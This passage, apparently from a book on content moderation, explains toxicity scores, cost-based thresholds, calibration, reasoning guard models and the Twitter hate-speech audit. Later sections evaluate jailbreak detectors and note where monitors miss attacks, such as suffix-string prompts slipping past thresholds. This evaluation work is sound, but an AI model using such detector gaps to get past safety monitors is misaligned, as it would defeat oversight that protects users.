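Some experimental evidence suggests that relationships matter. In the 2026 mental-health experiment, hiding toxic posts did more harm to people who saw more content from peers and less from large accounts. For each standard deviation increase in the share of posts from peers, the harmful effect grew by 0.11 standard deviations. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest moderating peers more lightly than influencers and institutions. That would be risky as a general rule, because bullies are often their victims' peers, and an average across ordinary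 users is a poor guide to the effect on people who are being bullied.

Some texts are dangerous whoever posts them, such as accurate instructions for making a nerve agent, and moderators can judge these almost entirely from the text. Harassment usually can't be judged from the text alone. Moderators sometimes have nothing else to go on, but platforms can often count the messages one account has sent another, check whether the recipient has blocked the sender and read the recipient's report.

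### A caption generator with near-zero scores

People can also mistake a low score for evidence that a text is harmless. *On the Wings of Imagination* (Shang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes HOMER, a system that writes funny captions for New Yorker cartoons. For a drawing of an office meeting with gigantic coffee cups, it produced "HR says we can expense a cow now."

To check for harm, the researchers ran the captions through Detoxify and averaged the scores for each of seven labels, including insult, threat and identity attack. The seven averages added up to 0.023 on one set of cartoons and 0.015 on another. The researchers concluded that the captions had "negligible harmful content".

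The average could be low even if a few captions were bad. If one caption in 40 scored 0.92 for toxicity and every other caption scored zero, the average would be 0.023. Reporting the number of captions above a threshold, and reading the highest-scoring ones, would have shown whether there were any bad captions.

A more serious problem is that Detoxify scores only the text, without the cartoon. For example, a drawing of the first woman on the moon might have the caption "About time someone dealt with the dust." The drawing turns an innocuous caption into the NASA joke about women and cleaning, but Detoxify would probably still give it a very low score.

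A low score gives little reassurance about such jokes. On the politely worded statements in ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. If a classifier performed the same way on 1,000 captions, 50 of which demean someone politely, it would pass about 38 of the harmful captions and 940 of the harmless ones. Harmful captions would make up almost 4% of those it passed, compared with 5% before the check.

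HOMER's captions may well be harmless, since New Yorker cartoons are mostly gentle. But there was some reason to check, because the system draws ideas from a database of about 336,000 jokes, including some from Reddit and HaHackathon, where half of the short jokes mocked a common target of hate speech. Shang and colleagues filtered this material by ratings of funniness, which could keep jokes that are both funny and contemptuous.

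The toxicity scores do support the researchers' narrower claim that the captions largely avoid abusive, threatening or sexually explicit language. Twenty people had already rated captions for relevance and funniness while looking at the cartoons, and the researchers could easily have tested the broader claim by also asking them whether each caption demeaned anyone.

### Prompts that look harmful and answers that enable harm

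A chatbot prompt that looks harmful also may not lead to an answer that helps someone do harm. For example, a request for a poisoning scene may produce only a story about palace intrigue. A user may still get usable instructions by asking a series of bland questions.

An answer enables harm, or is actionable, if it gives someone practical help they would otherwise have lacked. It has to be correct, specific enough to follow, and add something to what a quick search would find. Tone is a poor guide to whether an answer is actionable. A dry technical answer can be much more dangerous than one in which a chatbot cheerfully agrees to explain a crime and then invents the details. The invented answer still breaks the chatbot's rules, but it gives a criminal very little help.

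Standard tests don't always make this distinction well. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) compared detectors that look for jailbreak prompts, mostly using signals inside the chatbot. They also hand-checked two standard benchmarks, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and found that the labels "did not reliably track actionable harm". They moved those results from the paper to its accompanying online material. They describe their remaining detection rates as the share of attack prompts caught, not the share of harmful answers prevented.

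A detector's catch rate can differ greatly from the share of harm it prevents. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 jailbreak prompts. Without it, the chatbot would have refused 70 of the 100, given useless answers to 20 and given dangerous answers to 10. The catch rate is 90% whether the detector caught all 10 dangerous prompts and prevented all the harm, or missed all 10 and prevented none. The title of Karne's paper, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, suggests that the second possibility deserves attention.

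A set of attack prompts can also contain fewer distinct harmful requests than it seems to. In one collection that Tehabsim and colleagues used, the prompts repeated the same request and differed mainly in the string of characters added at the end. A detector could do very well on it by recognising that single request, so the researchers built a replacement with 850 different requests.

Developers have good reason to keep using imperfect labels, because checking whether instructions for a weapon work requires rare expertise, and following them would be dangerous and often illegal. Counting attack prompts is much easier and is a sensible way to compare two detectors on the same attacks. To claim that a detector prevents harm, a developer also needs to run the prompts without the detector and have experts assess the chatbot's answers.

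### What a score can support

Scores are most useful for comparing similar texts. If the average score of a recipe forum's comments falls after a rule change, hostility has probably fallen too, provided that the classifier version is the same and its errors are much the same before and after. The errors would differ between the recipe forum and a gaming forum where friends swear at each other, so their scores are harder to compare. Even on one forum, someone should read a sample from each month to check that commenters haven't just switched to milder swear words.

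Scores can also help order a review queue. A moderator with time to read 100 of the day's 1,000 comments will usually find more abuse in the 100 with the highest scores than in a random 100. A false alarm then takes a minute to read, and no comment is removed because of its score alone. If the classifier scores threats and insults separately, the platform can give threats more weight, so that a possible threat ranks above a definite insult.

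The moderator should also read some low-scoring comments, picked at random or because a user reported them, since a message like the one about the daughter's school could easily score low.

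## Choosing a threshold

A moderator can work down a ranked queue without a threshold, but a system that removes, labels or blocks text needs one. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, so it varies with the action the system takes.

### The cost rule

Suppose a calibrated classifier gives a post a probability $p$ of being harmful. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a wrong flag and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss, and count correct decisions as free. Flagging the post has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is at least as cheap when

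$$(1-p)\,C_{FP}\le p\,C_{FN}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p\ge\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The right threshold depends only on how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. A platform that considers a wrong removal four times as bad as a miss should remove posts that score 0.8 or higher. An operator who leaves a guard model at the usual 0.5 treats refusing a harmless request and answering a harmful one as equally bad, perhaps without having thought about it.

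Here are some invented costs for three actions, on a scale where an abusive post that stays up does 10 points of harm:

| Action | Cost of a wrong flag | Cost of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 40 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Warning label | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Human review | 0.2 | 9.8 | 0.02 |

A label annoys an innocent author less than removal does, but it prevents only half the harm, so failing to apply one loses 5 points instead of 10. Review takes 0.2 points of a moderator's time whether or not the post is abusive, so failing to review an abusive post loses 10 minus 0.2. (This assumes that the moderator always decides correctly and in time.)

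No single threshold suits all three actions. If the platform removed everything above 0.02, it would delete 49 harmless posts for every abusive one among those just above that threshold. If it reviewed only posts above 0.8, nobody would read a post with a 70% chance of being abusive, even though reading it would add 0.2 points and prevent 7 on average.

The thresholds also shift when a platform can label a post as well as remove or ignore it. At a probability of 0.8, removing the post and ignoring it both carry an average penalty of 8 points, but labelling it carries only 5. Labelling keeps the lower penalty until the probability reaches 0.875, so adding this milder option raises the threshold for removal from 0.8 to that level.

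These harms are hard to quantify, but in *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) used crowdsourcing to measure how much value people see in rejecting a machine's decisions about hate speech. A platform can also start with a simpler question, such as how many abusive posts it would leave up to avoid one wrongful removal.

The rule applies to the least certain post a platform flags, so the platform can't use precision, which averages over all flags, to check whether it follows the rule. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and a platform removes 900 posts that each have a 0.85 probability of being toxic and 100 that each have a 0.35 probability. Its precision is 80%, but 65 of the 100 less certain removals are mistakes, and the rule would have left all 100 posts up.

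### Rare harm and balanced scores

Precision depends on the base rate $\pi$, the recall $R$ and the false-positive rate $F$:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) found that about 0.29% of tweets in September 2022 were hateful. At that rate, 100,000 posts include 290 hateful ones, and a classifier with 80% recall catches 232 of them. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it also flags 4,986 harmless posts, so only about 4% of its flags are right. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% raises that to about 19%. For 80% of its flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 1,700 harmless posts.

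A score normalised to an even split of toxic and harmless text, as Perspective's was, greatly overstates the probability that a post is toxic when toxic posts are rare. The correction from the opening section multiplies the odds by $\pi/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of posts that are toxic. If that share is 5%, a score of 0.9 gives odds of 9 × 0.053, or a probability of about 32%. A platform that removed posts at that score, believing it was 90% sure, would be wrong about two times in three.

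Running the correction backwards gives the score at which each action in the cost table becomes worthwhile:

| Action | Probability needed | Score, if 5% are toxic | Score, if 0.29% are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Warning label | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.997 |
| Removal | 0.80 | 0.987 | 0.9993 |

These figures assume that the score was perfectly calibrated on the balanced set, and few classifiers' scores are reliable to four decimal places. Hartmann and colleagues note that the published guidance on Perspective thresholds had been checked only on particular datasets and tasks. Researchers often chose their own thresholds without reporting them.

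A high raw threshold can therefore correspond to a low probability of toxicity. Coral's default threshold for warning commenters is 0.8, which corresponds to a probability of about 7.5% when 2% of comments are toxic. By the cost rule, that threshold is right if missing a toxic comment is about 12 times as bad as giving an unnecessary warning, which seems reasonable when the commenter only has to reconsider the wording.

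### Temperature scaling

The base-rate correction adds the same amount to the logarithm of every score's odds. Temperature scaling divides that logarithm by a constant $T$ instead:

$$\log\frac{s'}{1-s'}=\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

With $T=2$, the new odds are the square root of the old ones. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.91, 0.8 becomes 0.67 and 0.1 becomes 0.25, while 0.5 doesn't change. Values of $T$ above 1 reduce overconfidence by moving scores towards 0.5, and values below 1 move scores away from 0.5. Developers usually choose the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled texts they kept out of training.

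Temperature scaling doesn't change how texts rank by score. A harmless joke that scores higher than a threat before scaling still does afterwards, so recall at any given false-positive rate stays the same. Temperature scaling also leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct for a balanced training set.

The best temperature for one set of texts may not suit another. Liu and colleagues tuned $T$ for their guard models on XSTest and then applied it to the other benchmarks. Average calibration error on prompts fell by at most 2.2 percentage points (from 28.5% to 26.3% for Llama Guard), and MD-Judge's error on answers rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Guard models are even less well calibrated on jailbreak prompts.

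A single temperature also can't fix errors that affect only some comments. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small encoder on Civil Comments. Its calibration error was 1.3% over the whole test set, but 8.7% on comments mentioning white people, 9.5% on those mentioning Black people and 14.4% on those mentioning Jewish people. Most comments mentioned no identity group and were already well calibrated, so the best temperature was 1, which leaves the scores unchanged. Part of the gap is probably a statistical artefact, because only 83 comments mentioned Jewish people and calibration error tends to come out too high when a small group is split into 15 bins.

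### Guard models that reason first

Choosing a threshold is only useful if a classifier's scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, July 2026) shows that they can be far from spread out. It compares two guard models that handle both text and images. ResponseGuard, which has 2 billion parameters, produces a score immediately, while the 3-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner-VL writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

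ResponseGuard and the reasoning guard were about equally good at detecting harmful answers, with F1 scores of 77.3% and 76.6%. ResponseGuard's calibration error was 4.3%, and temperature scaling with a single temperature reduced it to 1.5%. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. When its false-positive rate was limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

Suppose a guard model gives a score of 1 to 800 of 1,000 harmful texts and 50 of 1,000 harmless ones, and 0 to everything else. Its false-positive rate is 5%, and no threshold will reduce it to 1%, because the 50 harmless texts have the same score as the 800 harmful ones. The operator could reach 1% by flagging only a random fifth of the texts that score 1, but this would reduce recall from 80% to 16%.

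Na's two guard models differ in size, design and training objective, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of reasoning better in *Reasoning's Razor* by running models with and without it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a Llama model tuned for safety caught 40.0% of harmful texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Reasoning generally improved accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would wrongly choose reasoning for uses that allow few false positives.

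The researchers also stopped the reasoning after each token and checked the score. For one harmless text, the predicted probability of being unsafe rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. The average score of wrongly flagged texts rose in the same way, presumably because a model that has written an argument for one verdict is very likely to give that verdict.

Asking a model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 didn't help. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, recall at a 1% false-positive rate averaged 30.6% with token probabilities and no reasoning, but 10.0% with stated confidence. Stated confidence seems to take too few distinct values to allow a precise threshold.

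Averaging the scores from the two modes worked better than using either alone. On one set of Covid questions, where the task was to detect made-up answers, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the average. Reasoning therefore doesn't always lower recall. Chegini and colleagues showed that averaging helps detect made-up answers, but they didn't show the same for harmful text.

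A classifier may lose little accuracy by skipping the reasoning. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained the same small Llama model to give verdicts with and without reasoning, and both versions had an F1 of about 81.4%. An operator considering a model like Reflect-Guard, which writes an analysis before its verdict, should check its recall at the false-positive rate they can accept.

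### The Twitter audit

Tonneau and colleagues' audit of Twitter is the best evidence on whether a usable threshold exists on a real platform. The researchers collected all 375 million public tweets and retweets from one day in September 2022, about ten minutes after each was posted. From these, they drew 45,000 original tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, 540,000 in all. Three native speakers labelled each tweet hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's own policy.

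Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Users had probably deleted some of the others themselves, and Twitter had suspended the accounts behind only 8.6%. After adjusting for other differences between tweets and their authors, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. The researchers found no clear difference between hateful tweets, violent or not, and neutral ones.

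They then tested whether popular open-source classifiers, Perspective's identity-attack score or GPT-5.1 could have done better. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. Even among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, 38% were merely offensive, such as tweets that contained swearing but attacked no protected group. GPT-5.1, which gave only a yes or no for each tweet, had high recall but very low precision.

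The best classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In a stream of 100,000 tweets with 290 hateful ones, the top 3,200 would contain about 145 of them. Removing those 3,200 automatically would delete more than 3,000 tweets that weren't hateful. But a moderator could find the 145 by reading those 3,200, instead of about 50,000 tweets in random order.

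Ranking quality varied greatly by language. Average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 0.31 for French, 0.11 for English and 0.02 for Turkish. A random order would score about the same as the base rate. Perspective scored best in all eight languages, but because of its closure this month, a platform would have to repeat the test with whatever replaces it. Newer models may do better, but the annotators agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa 0.50), which limits how well any classifier can match their labels.

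### How many moderators would it take?

Tonneau and colleagues simulated a team of moderators reading the highest-ranked tweets first. They ranked each tweet by

$$S=h\times\log(1+e)$$

where $h$ is the classifier's score and $e$ is the number of likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes. Each moderator worked eight hours a day and read 100 tweets an hour, and three moderators read every tweet. A team of $M$ moderators could therefore decide on $M\times 100\times 8/3$ tweets a day, or about 267 per moderator.

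The researchers estimated how much exposure to hate this would prevent, using early engagement as a stand-in for exposure. With the staffing that Twitter reported in 2023, the average across six languages was 24.5%. The cost of preventing 80% across all eight languages, as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue of 5.08 billion dollars, depends heavily on how the team works:

| Readers per tweet | Tweets per hour | Moderators needed | Cost of preventing 80% of exposure | Cost of reviewing 80% of hateful tweets |
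|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 7.9% | 16.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 7,222 | 2.6% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 1.3% | 2.8% |

The number of moderators is for preventing exposure to hateful tweets, which is cheaper than finding all of them because a few get most of the attention. Two-thirds of hateful tweets had no engagement in the first ten minutes, and the top 11% received 80% of the engagement. Moderators' wages were 20 dollars an hour for English and lower for other languages, down to 4.53 dollars for Arabic, to reflect local prices.

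Some of the simulation's assumptions probably make triage look better than it would be in practice. Engagement in the first ten minutes is used both to rank tweets and to measure the exposure prevented, but that engagement has already happened by the time a moderator sees the ranking. The real benefit depends on how well early engagement predicts later engagement. The simulation also assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they read and act before anyone else sees it. Tonneau and colleagues call their cost estimate an upper bound because three people read every tweet, but it leaves out management, training and software.

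The ranking formula also gives a score of zero to any tweet without early engagement, because $\log(1+0)=0$. A threat that only its target has seen would go to the bottom of the queue, however high its hate score. This ranking makes sense for reducing how much hate the public sees, but protecting individuals requires a separate queue for replies and reports.

The researchers argue that moderation on this scale is affordable because it would cost less than the maximum fines. For English it would cost about 1.3% of revenue, while the maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act is 10%. For German it would cost about 21 million dollars, while the maximum under the law in force at the time was 50 million euros. But a company would weigh the cost against the fine it expects, so moderating English tweets would save money only if the chance of the maximum fine was above about 13% a year.

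### Automatic removal or triage

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that platforms should use classifiers to choose what human moderators review, and let the moderators decide what to remove. They say platforms have instead been replacing moderators with automation to save money, and that this leaves more hate online while removing more legitimate speech. *Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection* (2026) also presents its system, ToxGate, as a triage aid that needs human oversight. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* suggests using scores to give commenters feedback, help moderators and let readers filter comments, and doesn't mention automatic removal.

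The best argument for automatic removal is speed, since a post can do harm while it waits for a moderator. The invented costs from earlier show how much this matters. Suppose an abusive post does $d$ points of harm before anyone reviews it. Review then costs $0.2+dp$ on average and automatic removal costs $40(1-p)$, so removal is cheaper when

$$p\ge\frac{39.8}{40+d}$$

If waiting for review does no harm, a platform should remove a post automatically only when the probability of abuse is above 99.5%. If half the harm happens before review ($d=5$), the threshold falls to 88%. A shortage of moderators lengthens delays and so strengthens the case for automation, although hiring more moderators would also shorten them.

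Automatic removal also requires a classifier whose top scores correspond to such high probabilities. In the Twitter audit, precision was low even among the highest-scoring tweets, so no threshold would have justified removing hate speech automatically under these assumptions. Automatic removal may be easier to justify for content that is easier to identify, such as exact copies of posts that moderators have already removed.

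Even a very high threshold can lead to harmless comments being removed. Surana tested two training methods meant to treat identity groups more fairly. Classifiers trained with either method scored between 1.5% and 4.3% of the harmless comments that mentioned white people, Muslims or gay people above 0.99, while ordinary training produced no such scores. These were only a few comments per group, but a platform that automatically removed everything above 0.99 would have deleted them without review.

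Hiding a post until a moderator has read it is a reasonable compromise. It stops the harm as quickly as removal does, and a post flagged by mistake is delayed instead of lost. It only works if moderators review posts soon, because some, such as a joke about tonight's match, will be stale by tomorrow.

Chatbots rarely have this option, since users expect an answer within seconds. ResponseGuard can check an answer after each sentence and stop it partway through. At a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. If 10 of 1,000 answers were harmful, it would stop nine or ten of them and interrupt about 282 harmless ones. An operator who can't accept that many interruptions needs a higher threshold, or a milder response such as asking users what they meant.

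### Leaving the middle to people

Many systems act automatically on very high scores, ignore very low ones and send the rest to human reviewers. Researchers call this selective prediction or abstention. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1957 and describes passing uncertain cases to a human expert or a more powerful model, or collecting more data. With the invented costs and no harm from waiting, people would review everything with a probability between 0.02 and 0.995. Few platforms have enough moderators for this, so the size of the team often sets the limits.

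A classifier can avoid most of its errors by abstaining when its confidence is low. When ResponseGuard abstained on the least confident half of its cases, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. The error rate of Surana's ordinary classifier fell from 5.35% to 0.75% when it abstained on 30% of comments. On the 20,000 test comments, moderators would read 6,000 and could correct about 965 of the 1,070 errors, or roughly one error for every six comments read.

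Abstention leaves the errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. In Surana's test, the error rate on comments mentioning white people was 20 percentage points higher than on comments mentioning no group before abstention, and 11 points higher after it.

Sarcasm and jokes reach a human moderator only if their scores fall in the middle band. The invented classifier that gave every cancer joke a score of 0.3 would send them all to review. Detoxify scored the complaint about a "stupid essay" at 99.7%, which would be above most review bands. In the Turkish sarcasm test, all 20 trained encoders missed the same 23 hateful entries. This suggests that many of those scores were well below the threshold, but confirming it would require seeing the scores.

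*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) points out that abstention works only as well as the confidence estimates it relies on, and tests a simple alternative. The system processes a post in plain English and a version that mixes languages, and sends the post to review if its actions on the two differ. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) uses disagreement between models instead. On 1,000 posts, its measure had a correlation of 0.41 with disagreement among human annotators, compared with 0.26 for a model's stated confidence. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about 17% of the variation in annotator disagreement.

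Disagreement between models is most useful when they make different mistakes, so a set of similar encoders would be a poor choice for Turkish sarcasm. Pairing an encoder with a general language model could work better. GPT-4.1 flagged 55% of the harmless sarcastic entries and BERTurk trained on SU-HS flagged 15%, so they disagreed on at least 40% of them. On harmless plain entries, the minimum disagreement is only 12%. Sending disagreements to review would therefore pick out sarcasm fairly well without a sarcasm detector, but it would miss hateful entries that both models passed.

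## Why a threshold stops working when the text changes

An operator measures a classifier's errors on one collection of texts, sets a threshold, and then applies it to texts that arrive later. If the later texts differ from the earlier ones, which researchers call distribution shift, the error rates can differ too. A threshold can also stop working because the rules or the classifier have changed. Each kind of change affects the standard measures differently:

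| What changes | Example | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kinds of text | Users switch from open abuse to sarcasm | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| The base rate | Hateful posts double after a terrorist attack, in the same style as before | Same | Same | Changes |
| What words mean, or what the policy forbids | "Snowflake" becomes an insult, or a forum starts to allow swearing | Can change | Can change | Can change |
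| The classifier | The provider retrains the model | Can change | Can change | Can change |

A change in the base rate alone affects only precision. The site in the opening section had a precision of 25% when 2% of comments were harmful. If that share doubles to 4%, precision rises to 40%.

The best threshold also changes when harmful comments become more common. Suppose the site's scores were calibrated when 2% of comments were harmful, and it removes comments that have at least an 80% chance of being harmful. If the share of harmful comments doubles to 4%, a comment that scores 0.8 has an 89% chance of being harmful, so the site should lower its threshold to about 0.66 to keep the same 80% standard.

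A new policy can change the error rates even if every text and every score stays the same. Suppose a forum bans both abuse and swearing, and its classifier flags 60 abusive posts and 40 that only contain swearing. All 100 flags are correct, but if the forum later allows swearing, the 40 flags on those posts become false positives.

Several changes often happen together. A terrorist attack can bring more hate, new topics and new insults in the same week. If precision then falls, the drop alone won't show which change caused it.

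### When more of the hate is sarcastic

The Turkish sarcasm test provides real figures for a change in the kinds of text. One of Metin and Keküllüoğlu's classifiers, BERTurk trained on SU-HS, had a recall of 0.787 on plain hate and 0.372 on sarcastic hate. If a share $w$ of hateful posts is sarcastic, its overall recall is

$$R=0.787\,(1-w)+0.372\,w$$

When the share of hateful posts that are sarcastic rises from 10% to 40%, recall falls from about 0.75 to 0.62. With the same model and threshold, the classifier misses about 125 more of every 1,000 hateful posts.

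The number of correct flags also falls by 17%. A manager who counts only flags could conclude that hate is declining. Moderation might cause the shift if users notice that the platform removes open abuse but not sarcasm.

If the sarcastic share of both hateful and harmless posts rose from 10% to 40%, GPT-4.1's recall would fall only from 97% to 92%, but its false-positive rate would rise from about 29% to 38%. An operator using GPT-4.1 would therefore mainly have more false alarms to deal with, while one using BERTurk would miss more hate.

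These overall figures are only as accurate as the assumed mix. About 38% of the hateful entries in Metin and Keküllüoğlu's test are sarcastic, but the test doesn't reflect how common sarcasm is on a real platform, where the share could be much lower.

### Test sets and ordinary tweets

Researchers usually build hate-speech datasets by searching for keywords, because a random sample contains very little hate. Two projects labelled large random samples anyway to find out how classifiers perform on ordinary posts.

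Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, used the same day of Twitter data as the audit in the previous section. They removed retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, or 240,000 in all. Three annotators labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

For *NAIJAHATE*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) collected 2.2 billion tweets from users whose profiles gave a location in Nigeria. They labelled a random 30,000, of which only 49 (0.16%) were hateful. They also built two test sets with far more hate. One combined tweets found by keyword search with tweets picked out by a model, and the other drew from the tweets that ten models scored highest.

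Both projects measured average precision, which depends on the base rate:

| Test set | Share hateful | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| HateDay, random tweets | 0.7% | 9.4% |
| Earlier academic datasets | Varies | 40% |
| HateCheck | More than half | 87.2% |
| NaijaHate, random tweets | 0.16% | 34% |
| NaijaHate, sets with extra hate | About 30% to 50% | 83% to 90% |

(The first three figures are averages over many models, and the last two are for the best models.)

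The test sets greatly overstate how well these classifiers would work on a real platform. Much of the gap comes from the base rate, so the classifiers aren't necessarily worse at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones. Reviewing the top-scoring 1% of the random Nigerian tweets would find 60% of the hateful tweets and include only 0.9% of the harmless ones. About 10% of the reviewed tweets would be hateful, but on a test set that was half hateful, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of over 98%.

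Measuring the effect of the kind of text requires keeping the base rate the same. The researchers in the Nigerian study did this by training one model, XLM-T, on different datasets and testing each version on the same random tweets. The version trained on HateXplain, a dataset of American posts, had an average precision of 0.6%, compared with 22.5% for the version trained on Nigerian tweets. The HateXplain version had scored 84.2% on posts held back from HateXplain, so it had learned its own dataset well. But it wrongly gave very high scores to a Hausa greeting that means "How are you", because one of the words looks like an American antisemitic slur.

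The random sample contained only 49 hateful tweets, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the difference between 0.6% and 22.5% is far too large to be due to chance.

HateDay suggests two further reasons for poor results on ordinary tweets. First, offensive tweets that attacked no protected group were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country. They made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Second, the hateful tweets had different targets from those in academic datasets. In German, for example, 66% of the hate was political, a type researchers have studied less.

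Classifiers did better where the targets of real hate matched those in the academic datasets (a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples), while the amount of labelled data made no clear difference. But the correlation may partly reflect how common hate was in each sample. India had a good match and high average precision, but it also had the highest proportion of hate, which raises average precision by itself.

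### Jailbreak detectors on real users' prompts

An operator can set a threshold using only harmless prompts. To allow 5% false positives, the operator scores a collection of these prompts and sets the threshold at the score that 5% of them exceed. Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether thresholds set this way still give 5% false positives when the harmless prompts come from real users.

One study set thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and tested them on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages to a chatbot. One of the study's detectors, MTK, compares the signals a prompt produces inside a chatbot with those produced by 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious. Its false-positive rate stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts but rose to between 12% and 27% on ToxicChat, depending on the chatbot. A service that received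 100,000 harmless prompts a day and planned for 5,000 false alarms would get between 11,600 and 27,200.

Setting the threshold on only 200 prompts could push the false-positive rate up to about 9% by chance, but not to 27%. Thresholds set on ToxicChat samples the same size as the Dolly set gave fewer false positives, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. Dolly prompts get lower scores than real users' prompts, partly because MTK's harmless reference prompts include some from Dolly. The problem also affected other detectors and appeared on WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts, where false positives exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and chatbot.

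The researchers then recalibrated the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested them on different ones. The table shows the results for MTK, including its detection of one family of attacks, called SAA, which add a string of characters to a harmful request:

| Chatbot | False positives, Dolly threshold | False positives, recalibrated | Average detection, 12 attack families | Area under ROC curve, SAA | Detection, SAA |
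|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57.0% | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74.2% | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 60.8% | 0.981 | 100% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55.4% | 0.850 | 2.6% |

(The last three columns use the recalibrated thresholds.)

Recalibration fixed the false positives but showed how much MTK's detection had relied on flagging too readily. Before recalibration, with the Dolly threshold, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2 and 93.3% on Llama-3.

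On Llama-3, MTK caught only one of the 500 SAA prompts, even though an SAA prompt had a 92% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one. For example, if every attack scores higher than 94 of 100 harmless prompts and lower than the other six, the area under the ROC curve is a high 0.94, but a threshold that flags only five harmless prompts lies above every attack and catches none. Lowering the threshold to just below the attacks' scores would catch them all and flag only one more harmless prompt.

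MTK's scores on Llama-2 were close to this extreme. Its detection of SAA prompts jumped from 11.4% to 100% when the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. An operator who could accept a few more false alarms could catch these prompts.

A stricter limit on false positives makes the gaps larger. At a limit of about 1%, no detector that used a chatbot's internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although the average area under the ROC curve was as high as 0.962.

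When the researchers replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with ones that resembled SAA, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same replacement lowered detection of SAA, and average detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

A much simpler detector that flags improbable strings of text caught every SAA prompt on three of the four chatbots, but only 12% to 25% of attacks on average. It couldn't replace MTK, but an operator could run both. If each had a 5% false-positive rate, together they could wrongly flag up to 10% of harmless prompts, so each threshold would need to be stricter to keep the total at 5%.

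Guard models read text instead of a chatbot's internal signals, and they may be more or less sensitive to where prompts come from than classifiers that read those signals. But a threshold set on curated prompts may also stop working for any classifier that scores real users' prompts differently from curated ones.

### The same texts with new scores

RealToxicityPrompts is the clearest case of a changed classifier, because the texts stayed the same. In 2020, the dataset used Perspective's scores to select about 100,000 sentences, with 25,000 in each quarter of the range from 0 to 1, and split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored all the texts in February 2023.

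After the updates, the top quarter of the score range contained about 5,000 sentences instead of 25,000, and the bottom quarter contained almost 49,000. The counts in the paper's table (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give a fall in toxic prompts of about 46%, rather than the 49% mentioned earlier. A platform with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged about half as many of these prompts after the updates, although the prompts had not changed. The fall could mean fewer false alarms or more missed abuse, and telling which would require new human labels.

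Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored text from the 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that ranked models by how often they produced toxic text. HELM had scored each model's text when it added the model, so the ranking mixed results from different versions of Perspective. Rescoring changed the results of 13 models and caused 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 improved from 35th place to 23rd. A Microsoft model's result stayed at 0.096, but it fell two places because other models overtook it.

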